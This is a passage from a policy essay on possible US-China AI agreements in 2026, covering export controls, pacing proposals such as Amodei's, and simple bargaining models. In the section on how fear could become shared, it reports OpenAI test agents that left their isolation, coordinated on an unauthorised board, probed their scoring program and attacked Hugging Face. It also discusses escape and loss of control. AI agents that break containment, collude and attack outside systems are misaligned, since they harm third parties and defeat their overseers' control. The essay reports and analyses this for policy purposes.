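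On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the lead was between six months and a year, and called it "clear, albeit not dominant". He wrote that the aim should be to convince China that it cannot catch up and had better strike a deal soon. Two months earlier, in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, he had said that China was staying six to eight months behind. His estimates therefore show no clear widening of the lead during 2026, though Washington has not tried the policy he recommends.

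### Anthropic, Bessent and Beall

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published during the Beijing summit, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes, and China will not match the newest American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage", which would also give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

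The company also argues for a lead on safety grounds. In a close race, it expects companies to release models with fewer precautions and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind. Dario Amodei made a similar point in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a team with a big lead can be more cautious. But a lead over China doesn't make the race among American companies any less close, so a company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals may still cut corners to beat an American one.

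Anthropic would also profit from what it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors that, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, threaten to take market share from it and OpenAI. The penalties it wants for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, would protect its products. Government support for American AI exports would enlarge its market. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, though it accepts that some sincerely believe in the threat. McGuire works for a think tank and reaches nearly the same conclusion, so Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its claims carefully but doesn't refute them.

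Bessent claimed that America's lead made the talks possible. He doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us", as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China*. The lead may explain why Washington is willing to talk, but it explains less about Beijing, which McGuire says has long wanted a dialogue. Bessent's claim also doesn't show that a lead can produce anything more demanding than talks.

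Mark Beall, who was the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy and now heads the AI Policy Network, would use American leverage immediately and for a narrower purpose. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall, he proposes a "competition floor". The United States would compete as hard as it could above the floor and tighten export controls, while the two governments would coordinate below it on the weaponization of AI and on runaway systems, because those dangers cross borders. He sought only two things from the May summit, one sentence acknowledging shared risk and an official on each side with the authority to build the coordination.

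Beall had just met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in China. They complained about export controls, limits on renting chips remotely and the blacklisting of companies, and then asked to discuss managing risk instead of competition. He takes this as proof that pressure works, but one would expect the same from people who simply wanted the pressure lifted. Beall thinks the Geneva talks of 2024 failed because Washington had no leverage, but chip controls already existed then, and the American lead may have been larger. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article of April 2026, recalls that people once assumed a lead of more than a year and puts the gap at only two or three months. Beall could reply that Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find unknown flaws in every major operating system, changed the stakes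 in April. If so, a frightening demonstration may have done more than the size of the gap to make Beijing willing to talk.

### Whether China would ask for limits on America

A large American lead could make China want limits on American AI. It could also let Washington detect and punish violations of a deal.

McGuire expects China to value even modest limits on American AI if the American lead is wide and growing fast and existing American systems already look like a grave threat. Some evidence suggests they can look that threatening. According to Anthropic, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote after Mythos appeared that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The bargaining model in the previous section also supports McGuire up to a point. If the follower lowers its estimate of its own chances from 40% to 20%, this creates a range of deals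 both sides would accept, even at a 5% risk of catastrophe. In those deals, the leader gets between 0.74 and 0.81 of the 0.98 available. It needs at least 0.74 to sign, so it will accept only limits that require it to give up very little.

A government that far ahead may see no reason to accept even those. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same month, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". Officials who think this way are unlikely to trade away part of a growing lead. McGuire himself knows of no arms control agreement between unequal states that made the leader give up its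 overall advantage, so on his reading of history, a deal would have to leave the American lead intact.

A decisive American lead would only delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities in China, where companies publish many of their models. Even with a 24-month lead, a Chinese model as good as Mythos would eventually appear, and if its developer published it, criminals could remove its safeguards. Washington would therefore still have good reason to seek limits on what Chinese companies release, but such an agreement would mainly restrict China.

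Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse such terms. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. McGuire's evidence about Chinese strategists strengthens this objection. If they think the Soviet Union hurt itself by conceding to a stronger rival, then weakening China would put it in the position in which they advise against signing. When Beall mentioned Soviet-American nuclear coordination in Beijing, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

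McGuire could argue that a state which knows it has lost will accept poor terms over none, as he thinks Mikhail Gorbachev did in 1987, but China would also have to believe the terms would last. If America's lead is growing quickly, China will expect Washington to demand more concessions every year, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Solving it by limiting compute would restrict the United States much more than the "modest constraints" McGuire mentions. If China didn't expect Washington to offer such limits, it might consider sabotage before the gap grew further.

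### Catching and punishing violations

McGuire also thinks a much weaker China would keep its promises, because it would fear that superior American models would expose any cheating and that Washington would retaliate. He considers an agreement impossible to verify at present, so he relies on better AI to make up for missing inspections, but he doesn't say how it would. Better AI might help analysts search satellite images or get into foreign networks, but a training run inside a sealed building with no outside connection would still be hard to find. David Sacks, a senior adviser to Trump on AI, also expressed doubt in September, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

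The more dependable benefit of a lead is that it lengthens China's break-out time, the time a cheating party needs to gain a decisive advantage from its violation. If China were 24 months behind, it would have to cheat for a long time before it took the lead, so Washington could wait for solid evidence and accept lighter inspections. Jervis would recognize Washington as a state that can survive being cheated. But the same lead would make the agreement more dangerous for Beijing, because the United States would need almost no time to exploit a violation of its own, and China would have weaker tools for detecting it and little power to punish it.

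Punishment also requires a government willing to bear the consequences. Most of China's leverage against American reprisals comes from its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" for this reason, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was declining to answer Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the trade truce. The Commerce Department did tighten its chip rules in November 2026, so this caution has limits. Still, a lead in AI did not free Washington to punish espionage, and it may not be enough to let Washington punish a breach of an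 AI agreement unless America also becomes less dependent on Chinese materials.

### How Beijing might respond to pressure

Critics of export controls argue that scarcity pushes China to build its own chip industry. An opinion piece in The American Conservative, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, warns that restrictions work for a while but encourage new suppliers, who then stay in business. It cites a strong Chinese model released in June 2026, which its developer reportedly trained on Chinese chips. Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, returned from a visit to China convinced that the chip controls had failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

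McGuire and Anthropic reject this. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and it expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to supply only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's self-sufficiency. McGuire cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, as a sign that China is becoming more reliant on American technology. The White House says its developer, Moonshot, trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

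One model was reportedly trained on Chinese chips and another allegedly on smuggled or rented American ones, but these two cases don't show whether export controls hold China back. The two sides of that debate may be considering different periods, since controls can reduce China's compute now and still give it a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Beijing's behaviour suggests that it would pursue independence in any case. NDTV reports that it has avoided buying Nvidia's H200, even when Washington was willing to sell it, to develop its own suppliers. A ban on that chip would therefore hurt China less than it appears to. Closing off rented chips in Southeast Asia would hurt more, but it requires help from countries that Trump's tariffs have alienated.

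The effect on the talks themselves is a more immediate concern. MacCarthy and Schonander reply to McGuire that nobody should use safety discussions to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, which is the purpose of export controls. Like him, they would leave those controls off the agenda. But McGuire hopes the dialogue will eventually lead to limits on both countries, while they want the two governments to act in parallel, with neither making its own precautions depend on the other's. They expect Beijing to see pressure over open-source models as a way of holding China back in the name of safety. Beijing already accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to create an AI monopoly, the Associated Press reports.

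An openly declared plan to widen the gap until China signs would make it harder for Chinese researchers and officials who take safety seriously to argue for it at home. Anthropic notes that growing numbers of people in China's laboratories and policy circles are worried about AI risk. McGuire might say that little is lost by confirming what Beijing already believes, which is probably true of the leadership but less so of these researchers and officials. And if Fearon is right that an adversary's firmness doesn't make leaders doubt their own chances, export controls would have to slow Chinese AI to change Beijing's estimate of its chances.

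### How large a lead, and when to stop

McGuire's 18 to 24 months and Anthropic's 12 to 24 are the only definite figures for the lead, and neither McGuire nor Anthropic explains why a deal should become possible at that point. Amodei has called for a lead "as large as possible", which has no upper limit. McGuire's real test is whether China concludes that it cannot catch up. Chinese leaders might not conclude this from a 24-month gap if they expected better chips in five years, but they might from a smaller gap that they saw growing every month.

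The Cipher Brief article questions whether any lead would be decisive, since AI improves continuously and has no threshold that confers a lasting advantage. Anthropic similarly describes an ongoing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If the contest never ends, the follower can always hope to do better later, so McGuire's condition may never be fully met.

None of these writers names a point at which Washington should stop widening the gap and start negotiating limits. Beall avoids the problem by proposing coordination now, though only on a short list of risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends a longer American lead to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. It also recommends developing verification technology and preparing diplomatic options at the same time. It proposes a trigger for pacing, but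 the trigger depends on how dangerous automated AI research has become, not on how far behind China is.

The missing stopping point matters because a threat gives the other side a reason to comply only if compliance ends the punishment. Goldstein and Salib meet this requirement, since they would threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks because he thinks Beijing wants talks mainly as a way to get chips. His controls can make China weaker and more pessimistic, but China could not earn relief from them by accepting limits. A deal would eventually require telling China what it would gain by agreeing.

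Widening the gap also takes time. Even if Chinese progress stopped, an eight-month gap would grow by only one month each month, so it would take ten months to reach 18 and 16 months to reach 24. If controls cut China's pace to half of America's, reaching those leads would take 20 and 32 months. Starting in late 2026, the United States would reach an 18-month lead in mid-2028 and a 24-month lead in mid-2029, after Trump's term ends. During that time both countries would be building stronger systems without agreed limits, and the crisis that McGuire doesn't want to wait for could happen before the United States has the lead it wants.

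## The case that shared fear of catastrophe is enough

Other advocates of a deal think it doesn't require either country to be far ahead. If both governments believed that racing could end in disaster for themselves, each would have a reason to accept limits, regardless of who was winning or how little they trusted each other. They also wouldn't have to wait for the American lead to widen, which might take years. But most of the AI disasters that officials talk about call for milder measures than limits on frontier AI, so the argument depends heavily on which disaster the two governments fear.

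### Three dangers and the deals they support

Misuse by terrorists and criminals is the easiest danger for rivals to discuss. Shortly before the Beijing summit, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) urged the two governments to make sure that AI models don't help anyone acquire biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It cites two academics, S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who point out that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would hurt the whole world, as the COVID pandemic did. But a government can deal with misuse by guarding its models and training them to refuse dangerous requests, while continuing to build stronger ones. Strict rules would also probably affect Chinese developers first, because in an evaluation that MacCarthy and Schonander mention, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests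 for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do.

AI could also start or worsen a conflict between the two states by accident. An early-warning system might misclassify a harmless event as an attack, or an agent that escaped from an American test might break into a Chinese power company, giving Beijing good reason to suspect Washington. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which a newsletter writer drafted with the help of an AI model called Astra, lists accidental nuclear escalation and turmoil in financial markets among the harms that both countries would suffer regardless of who built the technology. The Lima principle, the Shenzhen understanding and the incident channel address this danger through fast communication and rules about use, and none of them requires either country to train a weaker model.

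Loss of control differs from other dangers because a state's own AI could cause the disaster. A state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence might place itself at the top of an international hierarchy, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might take that place instead. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds that racing makes AI harder to control because it leaves developers little room for careful work. A government that believes this can't protect itself just by guarding its models or keeping a human in the chain of command. It has to slow its own most advanced work and get its rival to do the same, and loss of control is the only danger that clearly gives it a reason to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go furthest, proposing that the two countries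 lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development.

### How much fear a deal needs

The small bargaining model described earlier treated a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. A disaster that killed millions of a country's own citizens would surely be worse than coming second. Let losing still be worth 0, and let a catastrophe be worth −D, so that D = 1 means a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. A range of acceptable deals then exists when

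(1 − r)(pL + pF) − 2c ≤ 1 − q + 2(r − q)D

The table keeps the leader's estimate of its chances at 80%, the follower's at 40%, and both c and q at 0.02. The last column returns to the two equal rivals who share a deal, and shows when one of them would choose not to race in secret even if it were certain to win. As before, the numbers are only illustrations.

| How bad a catastrophe is (D) | Shared risk at which a deal becomes possible | Risk in its own secret project that would deter a side from cheating |
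|---|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than losing) | 15.0% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 6.3% |

If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, a government should hesitate to cheat even if it sees only a 6.3% risk in its own project. Fear of loss of control could therefore sustain a deal as well as start one. But D measures the catastrophe relative to the stakes of the race, so it shrinks if losing looks terrible too. When Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, or Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", their statements put them close to the top row of the table. Fear also matters only to the extent that a deal would reduce the risk. If r and q were equal, D would drop out of the formula.

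*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the same choice in more detail and finds four possible situations. In the first, both states fear loss of control so much that each finds it rational to pause. In the second, both race. In the third, both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other would exploit its restraint. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the follower races to close the gap. A binding deal would help most in the third situation, because both states already prefer a mutual pause and lack only assurance that the other would keep to it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute wrote the paper and used a 15% chance of catastrophe, the median from a survey. That median doesn't show what Trump or Xi believes. The institute also has a stake in the conclusion,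 because it campaigned for a pause in 2023.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. They saw a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they did not specify how to pace it. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

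Dario Amodei offered a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), and he gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, after a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face that July, he worried that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

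Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. They have plenty to study in current models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.

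His plan has three steps, though not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify compliance.

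For China, the third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Sinha objects that satellites could count the missiles those talks limited, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that companies might get around limits on inputs such as compute. The lowest level is much easier to imagine, and Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make bioweapons. But such a treaty would address misuse, while both of his reasons for pacing concern loss of control.

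The plan also has to keep the United States in front. Amodei writes that the lead over the Chinese Communist Party limits how far American companies can slow down, since Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He therefore wants tighter chip controls, better security at AI companies and a crackdown on distillation. This is coherent, because a bigger lead would leave more time for safety work. But McGuire put the lead at six months to a year that same month. Using up the whole lead would provide at most the shorter of the two periods Amodei hopes for, and would leave the two countries level. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on as before, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. Unless the lead grows considerably, the rest of the time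 Amodei hopes for depends on Chinese restraint.

Slowing down would be less risky for the United States if Chinese progress depended on American progress. *America First*, a reply to the employees' letter, raises the possibility that the United States could control the pace of AI development alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, would weaken this effect, since Chinese companies that could no longer copy American models would have to learn to advance independently.

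Beijing objected to the combination. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that shutting China out of AI innovation would itself increase the risk of losing control. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, welcomes the planned incident channel but still couples coordination with China to "holding the line on export controls". Chips are the main thing holding China back, so Beijing can hardly treat them as a side issue,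 even if Amodei could answer that Soviet and American negotiators limited missiles without selling each other components.

### The case for raising pacing with Beijing

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, thinks the two governments should discuss pacing even though they don't trust each other. Its report, published before Xi's September visit, bases the argument on self-interest. The Chinese Communist Party's main aim is to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders believe they control their own companies and worry more about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, they should want to know how Washington plans to prevent that.

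The report proposes five results for the talks:

- a line for urgent safety concerns
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint commitment to publish research on alignment and control
- a statement by the two presidents about loss of control

The September summit produced a promise of the first and a scheduled dialogue, though nobody announced that the dialogue would cover pacing. The definition would have been the most valuable of the five. Chinese state television had asked in August for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition, so Washington could have used Beijing's own phrase.

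Publishing safety research looks easier, and the think tank argues that the United States might benefit from it even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their models safer. This is probably true of many techniques. But although a method that makes a powerful model more obedient lowers the risk at that level of capability, it also makes the model easier to sell and could let the developer move to the next level sooner.

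On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this objection depends on what China does. If Bessent meant it literally, a credible Chinese offer to slow down would remove the objection. But if he also values American leadership for its own sake, as his other remarks suggest, the offer might not change Washington's position.

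### How the fear could become shared

Scientific evidence is the least dangerous way to convince both governments. It can overcome their suspicion of a rival's warnings if the other side can check it, for example by repeating an experiment on its own models. Evidence is also more convincing when it embarrasses the people who present it. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the United States could influence China by honestly showing what American researchers are observing and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for Chinese questions. Describing an American company's failure in detail to its main rival would have been fairly embarrassing for Washington, which would have made the warning more credible.

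The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. More than half of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked. Amodei adds that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

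This was a near miss because it caused little damage, but a more capable swarm might have done far more. OpenAI had no hostile intent and didn't recognise at first what its own systems had done, which makes the incident better evidence for loss of control than any misuse case. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and Anthropic had disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

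The companies changed more than the governments did. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings. In late September several large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that, according to Amodei, supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The incident probably also helped put the US-China channel on the agenda, but it did not lead either government to limit development. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August to oppose a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, and that their calls stopped it.

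A near miss seems to persuade mainly people who understand how it could have gone worse, and the lack of damage may reassure everyone else. A disaster would be harder to ignore, and the treaties of 1963 came soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but nobody can choose the size of the first disaster. If a limited disaster were three times as likely in any given month as an irreversible one, the irreversible one would still come first in a quarter of cases. Governments might also draw the wrong lesson from a limited disaster. After an attack by criminals, they would tighten controls on who can use AI. After an attack by runaway American agents on Chinese hospitals, Beijing might retaliate before it believed that nobody had ordered the attack. The Center for American Progress sensibly concludes that the two sides should prepare definitions and contacts now, so that they have something to agree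 on quickly if fear suddenly increases.

### When fear makes a government race harder

A government that thinks its rival is reckless may respond to danger by speeding up. Suppose Washington puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if American companies win and 40% if Chinese companies do. With even chances of winning, racing would carry a 25% risk, while dropping out would raise it to 40%. Greater fear of catastrophe would therefore make Washington more determined to win. Amodei reasons partly this way when he writes that Chinese projects will "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

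Fear of losing can have the same effect. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Chinese leaders who expected a rival to dominate them would be very frightened, but of defeat, which lowers D in the model above. Describing a Chinese lead as a grave danger has the same effect on Americans. Anyone who wants fear to produce a deal therefore has to make loss of control more vivid than defeat.

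Supporters of a deal can reasonably reply that although the example of the reckless rival shows that Washington shouldn't stop alone, a deal that cut the risk to 2% would be much safer than either racing or dropping out. The more careless the rival, the more Washington would gain if the rival kept its promises. But Washington would probably also expect a government that was careless about accidents to be careless about its promises. Fear makes the deal more valuable in this case, but only inspection or some other assurance could make it believable.

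### A danger that each side sees in the other

American and Chinese leaders could both fear losing control of AI, but each expect the other country's laboratories to cause it. If the Center for American Progress is right, Beijing worries most about American laboratories, whereas Amodei worries about Chinese ones. Each side would then want limits on the other and see limits on itself as a concession. The two governments could still agree to limit both sides, but they would bargain much harder than if each thought its own companies might cause the disaster.

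Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, and that American companies are not preventing misalignment either, since OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes the same systems would obey the Chinese state when he discusses China. Amodei partly anticipates this objection by mentioning both the alignment risks of Chinese projects and the military power those projects would confer if they avoided the risks, but his argument still encourages Americans to see the danger as arising elsewhere.

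In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci suggests that both sides should talk about what everyone stands to lose. He cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against common threats, though he admits the research didn't cover leaders. Washington would give up little by softening its language, but doing so wouldn't convince either government that its own laboratories are dangerous.

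Outside scrutiny of those laboratories might. In the same August post, Chinese state television demanded that Washington investigate its own companies and subject them to independent audits before asking China to restrict its models. Amodei's embedded evaluators would partly meet that demand, but The New Indian Express column points out that the companies would invite and pay them, whereas a bank examiner works for the regulator. David Sacks has also noted that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. If a senior American official doubts the evaluators' independence, Beijing has even less reason to rely on them. If inspectors in each country answered to its government, each side would have a better chance of learning about its own failures and of believing the other's reports of failure.

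## The case for an exchange between near equals

Other advocates of a deal start with its terms. If the two countries are close enough that neither can count on winning, each could give up something the other wants. Washington could then seek a deal before Beijing despaired of catching up, and without either government being terrified of AI. Both would have to accept the terms, and China has been fairly open about some of its own.

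### Beijing's terms

On 28 September 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo Jiakun said the new AI dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Cai Cuihong similarly wants to include developing countries, not just a few technological powers, aisafetychina reports.

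A central UN role would give Beijing a forum in which the United States could not write the rules alone. But Beijing doesn't seem to treat such a role as a condition for a bilateral deal, since it agreed to the September dialogue without one. In May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, even wrote that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance.

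Export controls are a more serious obstacle. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policymakers moved in 2021 and 2022 from trying to prevent the misuse of AI in general to trying to slow China in particular, and imposed sweeping controls from October 2022 to do so. Chinese commentators see American safety proposals as part of the same effort. Global Times' *US AI ‘speed debate’ should overcome Cold War mentality* argues that a slowdown meant to freeze an American advantage will struggle to win equal participation or lasting trust. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, thinks American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei couples pacing with tighter chip controls.

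The first of these commentaries also says that China could accept exchanging safety assessments of the newest models, information about major risks and ways to prevent misuse, as long as trade secrets were protected. None of these exchanges would limit Chinese AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post that draws on Reuters and Nikkei, Washington wanted the September summit to produce help against AI-directed cyberattacks, more sharing of threat information between laboratories and a discussion of distillation. Beijing wanted looser export controls, and had separately sought access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Beijing's public terms therefore cover how it wants Washington to treat it and what it wants to buy, but not what it would give up in return.

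### Goldstein and Salib's offer

In an October 2026 Lawfare article, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib suggest that Washington could ask China for an agreement to slow down together. This is less ambitious than what they proposed earlier. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that collaboration was the rational American response to China's advances, and a month later *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed that both governments back a single laboratory.

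The paper's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, proposes giving up "throttling", its term for holding back Chinese AI by restricting chips, in exchange for "pacing". Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No* summarises the bargain: Washington would end its chip restrictions, and both countries would slow AI development. The United States would lose its main tool for staying ahead, but its companies could slow down without Chinese companies racing past them. China would get access to chips and a limit on American laboratories in return for accepting a limit on its own. If China refused, the chip restrictions would continue.

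Goldstein and Salib admit that without throttling, Chinese systems could quickly catch up and might even take the lead. They still conclude that "accepting U.S.-China parity is likely the price" of a safety deal, because neither country would let the other pull far ahead. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in spring 2026, similarly draws on nuclear history to predict that there will be no credible conversation about control until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

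The threat is easy to believe because it mostly requires Washington to continue a policy that has support in both parties. The rule of 16 November showed that Washington could also do more. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that the rule targets overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Investors evidently took the rule seriously, since Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13% in about two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

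Washington's promise to stop throttling is harder to believe. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation", and McGuire also rejects such concessions. GZERO Media expects Congress to attach further controls to the annual defence bill. If a president relaxed the rules, Congress could restore them a year later. Beijing may therefore believe that refusing the deal would bring more throttling, but suspect that it would face more throttling even if it accepted.

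China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, offers a useful test of the threat. It takes from the political scientist William Norris three conditions for economic pressure to work:

- The side applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does.
- The target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price.
- The demand must be small enough for the target to accept, since no amount of economic pain will move a state off an interest it considers existential.

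Throttling only partly meets the first condition. American AI companies don't need Chinese chips, but the essay notes that China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare-earth supply and has already restricted exports. On the second condition, Phillips-Robins (2025) calculated in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's H200 was about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip, and Huawei didn't expect to match the H200 until late 2027. Even then, Huawei may not be able to make enough chips. The Institute for Progress, quoted in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working*, put Chinese chip production at 1–2% of American production in 2026.

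Goldstein and Salib's plan improves on McGuire's most on the third condition. Both plans would put pressure on China through its chip supply, but Goldstein and Salib's would demand that China slow down alongside the United States, which is much easier for China to accept than McGuire's demand that it stay behind.

In the small bargaining model, with estimates of 80% for the leader, Washington, and 40% for the follower, Beijing, and a 5% risk of catastrophe, a bargaining range opens only if the threat of throttling lowers Beijing's estimate to about 27%. If the threat also raises Washington's estimate to 85%, Beijing's has to drop to 22%. The threat therefore has to lower Beijing's confidence by more than it raises Washington's. If both change by the same amount, the estimates still add up to 120% and no range opens.

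### Whether Washington would accept parity

In the same model, a leader that puts its chance of winning at 80% would accept an equal split only if it thought racing carried at least a 36% risk of catastrophe. At a 5% risk, it would accept an equal split only if it put its chance of winning at about 54% or less. A leader that thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning is good would accept an equal split at a risk of about 7%. Unless the leader greatly fears catastrophe, then, it would accept an equal exchange only if it agreed that the race was nearly even.

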